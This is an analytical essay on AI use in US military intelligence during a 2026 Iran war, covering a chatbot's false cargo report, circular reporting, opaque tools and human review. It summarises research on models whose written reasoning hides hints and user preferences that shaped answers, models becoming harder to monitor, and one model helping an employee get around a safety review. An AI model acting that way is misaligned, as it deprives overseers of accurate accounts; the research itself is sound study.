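The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations before the strikes. But it adds that the details of how Claude was used are not public. Without the simulation results, there is no good basis for saying that the simulations predicted a collapse, let alone that their predictions persuaded the president.

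The most detailed account of the decision suggests that the optimism behind it came from people rather than AI. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) reprints New York Times reporting based on anonymous interviews and describes a presentation Netanyahu gave Trump on February 11. Netanyahu's team said that Iran's missile programme could be destroyed in a few weeks, that its government would be too weak to close the strait, and that bombing could help the opposition overthrow the government. Omar's article attributes very similar optimism to AI.

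US intelligence officials assessed the presentation overnight. They concluded that killing Iran's supreme leader and crippling its military were achievable, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government were unrealistic. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that a war would use up scarce munitions and that securing the strait would be extremely difficult. Trump assumed Iran would give in before it closed the strait. He said regime change would be "their problem", and several advisers said he had effectively made up his mind weeks before he gave the order.

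No AI tool appears in this account, though staff may have used AI to prepare the military estimates that Caine and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented. But Trump already had an optimistic case from an ally he trusted, and he heard the main warnings against it. RUSI says the capture of Maduro in January had also inflated his expectations for Iran. The claim that sycophantic AI led the United States into the war is therefore probably wrong. AI simulations may still have made planners too confident about how quickly the military campaign would succeed. The prompts and results from February would be the best way to test this.

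AI may have contributed to overconfidence in a different way after the war began. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of the strikes for military victory. By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

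## How a false report gains credibility as it is passed on

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified it as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The public account is CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the episode.

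### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees the US military's special forces. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's story, describes the steps. The analyst started with intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, its cargo list. The chatbot combined this with open-source information and classified intercepts from government databases, and reached the wrong conclusion. With AI's help, the analyst next wrote this conclusion up in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent it out.

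CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The classified intercepts make a government system more likely, unless the analyst entered them into a public chatbot. The distinction may not matter much for accuracy. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

Officials stopped the response when it was well advanced. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and a third source said military aircraft were in the air, according to CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

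One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim, unlike the first, is a guess about what China would have done. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), US special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in late 2025, seized Chinese-made parts thought to be bound for Iran's missile programme and let the ship go. That boarding did not start a war, but boarding a Chinese ship during one would still have been a large risk to take on the basis of a chatbot's answer.

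### What is still unknown

CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. The public accounts also leave out what the analyst typed, whether a supervisor read the report before it went out, and what made officials look at it again.

A confirmation-driven report is one whose conclusion was shaped by what its requester expected or wanted. This case doesn't yet qualify, because there is no public evidence that anyone pressed the analyst for a nuclear finding. There was certainly pressure to use AI, but it didn't favour one conclusion about the ship over another. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military "AI-first", and promised to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers.

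The analyst may have expected a nuclear cargo even if no superior had suggested one. The United States was at war with Iran, partly over its nuclear programme, and had seized Chinese parts at sea only months before. If the analyst asked whether the manifest could include nuclear components, sycophancy may have contributed to a "yes". If the analyst just asked what the ship was carrying, the error probably had another cause. A saved copy of the conversation would show which question the analyst asked.

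Little is known about what changed afterwards. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying their output. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), three Democratic senators then asked for investigations by inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs. The senators also wanted to know whether there had been other serious failures that the public had not heard about.

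### How a chatbot could get the cargo wrong

A language model produces invented details, commonly called hallucinations, in the same way as true ones, and usually in the same confident tone. US intelligence officials have known about the problem for years. Fortune (2024) reported that they were wary of generative AI early on, and quoted a comparison of it to a "crazy, drunk friend".

"Misidentified the cargo" could describe several different mistakes, though most coverage of the ship calls the error a hallucination. The chatbot may have made up the components, with no basis in the manifest or the intercepts. It may have misread a real entry. Some pumps, valves and metals have both ordinary industrial and nuclear uses, so it could have mistaken a crate of vacuum pumps for centrifuge parts. US analysts made this kind of mistake without AI in 2002, with Iraq's aluminium tubes. Or the chatbot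 may have linked a genuine intercept about a nuclear shipment to the wrong ship.

A reviewer would need a different check for each of these errors. Looking for the source is enough to expose an invention, because there isn't one. To catch a misreading, the reviewer has to open the manifest and know something about pumps. A mix-up between ships could pass both checks, since the source exists and does mention nuclear components. To catch that, the reviewer would have to compare the ships' identification numbers.

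### Why the format mattered

The second use of AI, to format the report, may have done more damage than the first. Officers who see an answer in a chat window know where it came from, but when the same answer reaches them as a standard intelligence report, they will normally assume that a trained analyst weighed the evidence and someone else read the draft.

That used to be a reasonable assumption. It took a person some time to write a report in the proper form, so the form was a rough sign that people had done the work behind it. A language model can produce the same headings and careful phrasing in seconds, whether anyone has checked the content or not. The officers planning the boarding apparently learned only at the last moment that AI had helped to write the report. If it had been labeled, they might have asked earlier whether anyone had checked it.

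The way the error came to light also gives reason to suspect that others have gone unnoticed. Boarding a Chinese ship is a serious enough step for somebody to ask for the evidence again. If the report had only put the ship on a watch list, it might still be in the files. Novak (2026) reports in *'Almost Started a War'* that one of CNN's sources described the error as part of a trend, but without figures we can't tell how common such errors are.

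### When copies look like confirmation

Suppose nobody had looked at the ship report again for a week. In this invented continuation, a naval headquarters repeats the report's claim in a daily summary. Another agency reads the summary and mentions the ship in a paper on smuggling. An ally receives the paper and sends Washington a warning about the ship. A commander now has four documents from four organisations, all based on one chatbot's answer.

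This is circular reporting, in which one source repeated in several documents looks like several sources. Some people use the term only for cases like the ally's warning, where a claim returns to the country it came from and appears to confirm the original report.

The cost of the mistake is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose the commander starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the ship is carrying nuclear components. In odds, that is 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report of this kind is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent report then multiplies the odds by three:

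odds after n independent reports = (1/9) × 3ⁿ

Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 9, or 10 percent, and each independent report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent, and three raise them to 27 to 9, or 75 percent. A daily summary that repeats the first report leaves the odds unchanged, because it would repeat the report whether the claim was true or false.

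| Reports received | Justified belief if they are independent | Justified belief if they are copies of one report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 50% | 25% |
| Three | 75% | 25% |

A commander who mistakes three copies for three sources will think that the claim is probably true when it is probably false.

Even 25 percent may be too high for a report like the one about the ship. The multiplier of three applies only if the report is better evidence than a guess. If the chatbot would have given the same answer about a ship full of furniture, its report also leaves the odds unchanged, and the right figure is still 10 percent.

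Many real cases fall between copies and independent sources. Two analysts who separately read the same intercept can catch each other's misreadings, but both will be wrong if the people on the call were lying. The second analyst's report might multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, bringing the probability to about 33 percent.

Language models could make circular reporting harder to spot. When people copy a report, they often leave traces, such as an odd phrase or a misspelled name shared by both versions. A model asked to summarise the report will tend to reword it and remove those traces. A machine-written report can also end up in the database that other chatbots search. An analyst who asks a different chatbot about the ship may get the same claim back, now with a citation to an official intelligence report. A record of where each claim first came from would expose the loop. Nothing public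 suggests that such a loop occurred with the ship, and officials seem to have caught the report before it spread far.

### The news coverage has the same weakness

Almost all of the dozens of articles about the ship repeat CNN's story, so they add little evidence to it, even though their number could make the story seem thoroughly confirmed.

Some retellings also added details. Novak writes that, according to the chatbot, the ship was delivering components to Iran's nuclear programme. But *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued on its commercial voyage, which is plausible but has no clear source. CNN quoted one person calling the report "entirely false", but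 *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, attributes those words to CNN's "sources".

The three senators cited "a public report" of the incident in their letter, and the material they released does not independently establish it, according to IANS. Readers could still easily mistake the letter for official confirmation, because two of the senators are the senior Democrats on the intelligence and armed services committees.

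CNN's account is still probably right in outline. At least three people between them described the boarding party and the aircraft in specific detail. The account would be stronger if readers knew that each of them had seen the events personally. If they all heard about the ship in the same briefing, they are closer to one source than to several.

### Curveball

A person can cause the same problem without any AI. An Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball", who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in factories mounted on trucks. The Germans passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them. The 2005 presidential commission found that the agency had not tried to establish whether he was telling the truth. American officers had almost no direct access to him.

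The October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq based its judgement about mobile biological weapons factories almost entirely on Curveball, an Iraqi defector. He admitted to the Guardian in 2011 that he had made them up.

He kept adding new details to his reports, but they all depended on whether he was honest. If he was lying, the hundredth report was as worthless as the first. The reports' consistency was only weak evidence of his honesty, because a careful liar is consistent too. An analyst who asks a chatbot ten follow-up questions about a ship is in a similar position. The answers may fit together well and still all depend on one misread line in its manifest.

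Readers of the Curveball reports had one advantage over the officers preparing to board the ship, because they knew that the claims came from a human informant. Some people raised doubts about him, including German officials, who warned the CIA before the war that he might be unreliable. Secretary of State Colin Powell still used his story at the United Nations in February 2003.

Powell told the Security Council that four sources supported the claim about mobile factories. One of them was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified as a fabricator in May 2002. The agency issued a warning about him but did not withdraw his original report, and analysts used it again in the October estimate.

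The same thing could happen with the report about the Chinese ship. Cancelling the boarding did not remove the report from every inbox and database it had reached. It is not publicly known whether the military tracked down all the copies, and a chatbot that finds a copy without the correction could repeat the claim.

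## Tools that cannot show their reasoning

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship after they looked more closely at the report behind it. Such a check is much harder when software doesn't show how it reached a result. An officer might click on the building by the rail siding and see only "active missile storage, 87%". The officer may be unable to find out where the 87 came from for four reasons, and removing one leaves the others in place.

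### Four kinds of opacity

The model's internal workings may be hard for anyone to interpret, including the company that built it. A neural network turns an image into a label through millions or billions of calculations, and the officer would learn nothing from a printout of them. The developer could give researchers the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and let them record its internal activity. Analysing these takes specialists and time, and the methods are still immature. If the weights leaked, an enemy could also study them for ways to fool the model.

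Some tools are opaque because the vendor withholds what it knows from the officer. The company could disclose what it trained the model on, how the model scored in tests, which version is running and what standing instructions it has. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, describe the model card, a standard form for some of this information that records a model's training data, intended use and limitations. Disclosure would mainly hurt the company commercially, because competitors could learn from the details. The company could limit that harm by showing them only to government testers bound to secrecy, but the officer would then have to trust the testers' summary.

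The answer may also rest on material above the officer's clearance, such as an intercepted phone call. The agency that holds the intercept could release a version without the sensitive parts, such as "a reliable source reported missiles here in 2020". Writing it takes time, and even a date can give a source away if only a few people knew about the missiles at the time. It is safer for a cleared colleague to read the intercept and tell the officer only how old it is and whether it supports the label.

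Sometimes none of these obstacles exists, and the screen just leaves the information out. Its designers could add the date of the newest source, the second most likely label and the number of independent reports. The main drawback is that these details take attention, which is scarce when an officer has hundreds of targets to get through. This is still the easiest problem to fix. In the furniture workshop case, the words "newest source: 2020" would probably be more useful than a complete map of the neural network.

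Courts, legislators and the public face two obstacles to understanding these tools, which the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", a term she discusses in the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). The outer box is the usual secrecy around national security, and the inner one is the model itself. A judge given access to the secret information would still be unable to see how the model reached its result.

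### Highlighted images, feature weights and citations

For images, a common explanation method colours the regions that affected the label most. One version covers a patch of the picture, runs the model again and records how far the label's score falls, then repeats this for every patch. If the coloured region is a shadow at the edge of the photograph, the officer can see that something has gone wrong. If the trucks and the double fence are coloured, the officer knows which parts of the image affected the label most, but the trucks would be coloured in the same way if they were carrying civilian goods.

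Explanations of scores built from records usually list weights showing how much each feature raised or lowered the score. Hughes and colleagues name two common techniques, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to one case, measures how the score changes and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula holds only for similar cases. SHAP divides the score among the features by averaging the effect of adding each one across every possible order.

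In an invented example, a program gives the average resident of a city a suspicion score of 20. Changing phones often would raise the score to 45 on its own, and moving often would raise it to 35 on its own. A man who does both scores 84.

| Feature | Effect if added first | Effect if added second | SHAP weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes phones often | +25 | +49 | +37 |
| Moves house often | +15 | +39 | +27 |

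The weights add up correctly, since 20 + 37 + 27 = 84, and they may usefully remind an officer that displaced families also change phones and addresses. But they don't show that 24 of the 84 points come from the combination of two habits and would disappear if either habit did. They also don't show whether changing phones has any connection with membership of an armed group, so the score could be wrong about the man even if the program's arithmetic is clear.

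Language models that cannot show their reasoning can still cite source passages. Hughes and colleagues report that intelligence analysts need accurate citations to verify what a language model writes. A citation lets analysts check individual claims, but it doesn't show which documents the model left out or whether the cited passage influenced the answer.

Models do not always give a source sensible weight. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that meaningless figures in a source influenced four models about as much as a plausible research method did. Turning on written reasoning did not correct this. Models also sometimes depart from a source they are supposed to follow. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined three models' written reasoning about what the study calls opposing sources. In about 65 percent of its cases, a Claude Sonnet model argued in its reasoning that the source was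 misinformation, then departed from it in the answer. GPT-4o's most common failure was harder to spot, because its reasoning discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Such departures matter in intelligence work, where an analyst may need an exact summary of an enemy's false claims.

### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The chain of thought reads like the explanation an officer would want. To test whether it explains the answer, researchers ask a question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful account should mention it.

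*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first results, from 2023. Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed justifications for the wrong answer. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

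In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Other researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a memorised table of rough sums. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

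In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the hint test to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of these cases for the worst model and 89.9 percent for the best. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, almost double its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

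Young also scored the same answers in two ways. One method used a language model as a strict judge of whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. The other began by searching for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|
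| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second row is closest to the situation of an analyst whose boss has already voiced an opinion. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the expert, but by the strict standard it revealed the expert's influence only about half the time. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for the boss's name would find it but could still miss how the boss's opinion had affected the answer.

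Much of this evidence also never reaches the user. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. An interface that shows only the answer would therefore hide most of the warnings the models do give.

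A newer experiment more closely resembles an assistant that searches an analyst's files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models questions on contested subjects, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also included a clue to the user's views, either in the user's message or in material that a tool had apparently retrieved, such as emails or notes. Between 43 and 58 percent of answers followed the user's preference. When the clue came from retrieved material rather than the user's message, every model was more likely to follow the preference with no record of that decision in its reasoning. The difference ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points.

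Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four, and in four of the seven it did so mainly by making the models less open about clues in the user's message. A second AI that read the whole exchange was only moderately good at detecting when an answer had followed a preference. Given one answer that had and one that had not, it would pick the right one about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A defense secretary's memo in the files that a model searches could therefore bias the draft without any sign of this appearing in the model's reasoning.

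These tests use multiple-choice questions with planted hints, which are artificial, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that they can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also summarises earlier evidence that a model's written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. A model working out a ship's route from twenty position reports probably has to write the steps down, so its text is worth reading closely, but a model that labels a building in one step may write its reasons after the answer is settled.

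That distinction may become less reassuring over time. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reading the model's internals, or changing its input

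If the text is unreliable, researchers can try to read the model's internal activity directly. Opinions differ on how far this can go. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account of how models work towards nearer-term safety uses. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. More optimistically, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. But understanding individual neurons doesn't yet explain why a model gave a particular answer.

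In the most direct test of that, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether a specific edit to the prompt would change it. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. They usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into the model.

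Their study also demonstrates a simpler method, which is to edit the input and run the model again. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misread a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two quantities from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review, and the researchers traced this to a standing instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Each such investigation cost one or two dollars.

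An analyst could do the same with the building. If deleting the six-year-old function code lowers the label's score from 87 percent to 30, the label mostly repeated an old database entry. This test doesn't require access to the model's weights or trust in the model's explanation of its output. But someone has to think of the right edit, and the result shows only what the label depended on, not whether the building holds missiles.

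### The duty to trace a judgement to its sources

US directives require analysts to cite the reports behind their judgements, and the equivalent British standards require analysis to be "auditable". Language models seem a poor fit for such rules. In *Language Machines*, a book review for the CIA's journal, the retired officer Barnes (2026) argues that language models should have no part in final estimates until they can really show their work. The Air Force staff who raised the problem of compliance with Directive 203 were more torn, writing in a note for Air University that nobody would trust a human analyst who invented sources, but that the ability to summarise everything the agencies know about a topic is too powerful to ignore.

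Barnes asks for more than the rules require of human analysts. Analysts must show how the evidence supports a judgement in a way somebody else can follow, but no directive requires them to describe what went on in their heads. A machine-written draft could meet the same requirement. If the draft states that the building stores missiles, cites a 2020 image and explains the inference, a reviewer can open the image and decide whether the inference holds, even if the model didn't actually reason that way.

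Checking every citation in the model's written reasoning will not reveal what the reasoning leaves out, such as the workshop's business licence, which the model skipped, or the assumption in the analyst's question that there were missiles. It is therefore reasonable to use the written reasoning as an argument that a reader can test against the sources, but not as evidence of why the model reached its conclusion. Most of the hint experiments concern this second use. An agency that checks citations still needs another way to find influences that the text leaves out, such as rerunning the question with changes.

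### How uncertainty reaches the people who decide

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the Turing Institute study to find out how analysts should tell senior officials about the limits of AI-derived intelligence. Hughes and colleagues drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, most of them in government. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to use the output of a fictional AI classifier to respond to a threat to an election.

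The officials scrutinized the AI's findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable relying on a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to determine why. Technical knowledge varied so much that the experts dominated parts of the discussion, and one participant did not feel confident enough to make a decision.

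Those results date from January 2024, and the officials knew that researchers were watching them and that AI was involved. The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship apparently didn't know about the AI, so they had no reason to apply the same scepticism. Even so, many interviewees thought that a final report usually needs to say only that AI played a part, because the analyst is responsible for taking its weaknesses into account.

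The study proposes a way to inform officials of those weaknesses. Analysts would see the detailed test results, such as error rates at different cut-offs and the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would inform the standard language that British assessments use for probability and confidence. Officials who wanted more detail could read a technical annex or attend a short expert briefing.

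A single confidence rating suits a minister with five minutes to spare much better than an officer choosing targets. "Medium confidence" could mean a mediocre model with fresh data or an excellent one with a six-year-old image, and the officer should respond differently to each. Accuracy can also mislead when real targets are rare, so it is more useful for the officer to know what share of similar flags later proved correct. A score of 87 percent should mean that about 87 of every 100 labels with that score are right, but the officer can't assume this unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes.

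The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a tool about as much as its record deserves. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report for a US national laboratory, considers how models could express uncertainty to analysts to support this. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* argues for the same approach in coalition operations, where data are often sparse and poor. Trust also depends on how forecasts are presented. Research described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* found that when experts showed model forecasts directly to laypeople, the future could seem so certain that the laypeople no longer saw a need for the experts.

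### When tested reliability is enough

People can't fully explain their judgements either. Analysts asked about the Iraq estimate said that pressure hadn't changed their views, but nobody, including the analysts, could verify this. Barnes concedes that human analysts also see patterns that aren't there, but argues that their errors are regular enough for others to study and counter. This argument is weaker than it seems, because researchers can run a model on the same case thousands of times, which they can't do with a person. On this view, an agency should care more about how often a tool is right than about whether its output can be explained.

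A good track record can justify using an opaque tool for tasks that come up often and have answers somebody can check soon afterwards, such as transcribing phone calls or finding vehicles in satellite images. If a detector has found 95 percent of the trucks in thousands of recent images of the same kind of terrain, with few false alarms, an analyst can use it without knowing how it works. Opaque tools are also easier to accept early in the process, where they only suggest what a person should look at next.

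Test results go out of date, though. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91 percent of machine-learning models got worse over time as conditions drifted from their training data. An enemy who learns how a detector identifies launchers can speed this up by changing how they look or move. Good test results are also weak evidence that a tool can predict rare events, such as a government's collapse, because there are too few past cases to test it on.

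Deciding what a particular building is used for falls in between. Militaries make this judgement thousands of times, but they often learn the true answer late or never, and the assessment after a strike starts from the same target folder, which may have been wrong. A tool that is right about 95 percent of 1,000 buildings is still wrong about 50 of them, and even a reliable average doesn't show which 50. Reviewers who could see the age and origin of the evidence behind each label would at least know where to start looking.

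## What human reviewers catch and miss

Reviewers who can see the age and origin of the evidence still need time to act on it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. A person's approval of every target is the usual reassurance about the pace of the strikes on Iran, which had more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

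The protection a human check adds depends on what the reviewer can find out. Suppose 50 of 1,000 target folders are wrong and a reviewer spots 60 percent of the mistakes, leaving 20. An equally good second reviewer with different information would reduce that to eight. But a second reviewer who opens the same folders, sees the same outdated images and applies the same test could easily leave all 20, in which case the second signature would add no protection.

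### Eighty-six seconds per target

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in 24 hours works out at one about every 86 seconds. Several teams working in parallel would have longer for each target:

time per target = (length of the period × number of teams) ÷ number of targets

Nobody outside the military knows how many teams checked the Iran targets. If twenty teams had worked without pause, each target would have received about 29 minutes of review.

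| Pace | Average gap between targets | Time per target with 20 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 in 38 days | about 4 minutes | about 84 minutes |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | about 29 minutes |
| 1,000 in one hour (a reported Pentagon hope for generating targets) | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

If each team worked a twelve-hour shift, the 29 minutes would fall to about 14. By comparison, routine vetting under the 2016 US rules works out to half a working day per target.

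The number of targets is uncertain too. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) gives nearly 2,000 for the first four days, while Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000. Twenty teams would have had about 58 minutes per target at the lower figure and 23 at the higher.

In half an hour, a reviewer can open the source reports and compare them with a recent satellite image, if there is one, but can rarely get a new image taken or an answer from another agency.

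All these figures are based on the assumption that the whole review took place during the strikes, which is almost certainly wrong for many of the targets. The United States had been compiling its Iran list for decades. If 800 of the first 1,000 targets already had complete folders and needed only ten minutes each, the same twenty teams would have had about an hour and three-quarters for each of the other 200. No public figure shows how many targets were ready in advance, so the 86 seconds measure how fast the strikes came rather than how long anyone spent checking.

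Advance preparation also has a drawback, because a complete folder gives a busy reviewer little reason to ask whether anything has changed.

### The Vincennes and the Kabul drone strike

Confirmation bias caused two of the best-documented American errors. In one of them the team had hours to think, so more time would not have prevented every mistake.

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew had received warnings of a possible attack around the July 4 holiday and knew Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. An operator briefly picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport, and reported an F-14. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was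 descending towards them, although the ship's data showed it climbing. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

The Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, called what had happened "scenario fulfillment". It concluded that a crew member appeared to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack the crew expected. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the case as one of people wrongly rejecting a machine, and write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner. The investigation supports a weaker claim, that Aegis recorded the right altitude and a civilian transponder signal but left the crew to work out what kind of aircraft it was.

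People can also rely too much on automated systems. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) that the usual practice was to rely on the automated settings.

The Kabul strike took place on August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. American analysts followed a white Toyota Corolla by drone for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers in his car probably held water. The missile killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children.

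The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The drone video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, but he said a viewer would have had to be looking for it.

The Vincennes crew had about seven minutes and the Kabul analysts had eight hours, yet both read ordinary behaviour as hostile. The extra time in Kabul may even have made the analysts' bias worse, because each stop the driver made seemed to fit an attack. Neither error depended on AI. A tool that collects more evidence about a suspect could strengthen the same bias if analysts use it only to look for signs of guilt.

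### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers have tested how often people follow a machine that is wrong, and their results vary widely.

The most alarming findings come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

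When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 percent in the second (423 people). Their accuracy fell from 72 percent before any advice to 54 percent after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. When it agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although neither its agreement nor its disagreement was evidence of the right answer.

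The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task bore no resemblance to real military identification. It was mostly a memory test. Participants couldn't look again once the symbol had gone, so taking a second opinion from the robot was reasonable for anyone who assumed it was competent.

In an experiment Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had seven or ten seconds to compare each aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. In rounds with advice, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst made a recommendation after they answered, which was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of these rounds. When the adviser was described as an AI, people who knew least about the technology switched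 about 20 percent of the time, those with some knowledge 25 percent and those who knew most 16 percent.

Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because some of the advice was right. The participants were also bad at telling the aircraft apart, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. In untimed practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing.

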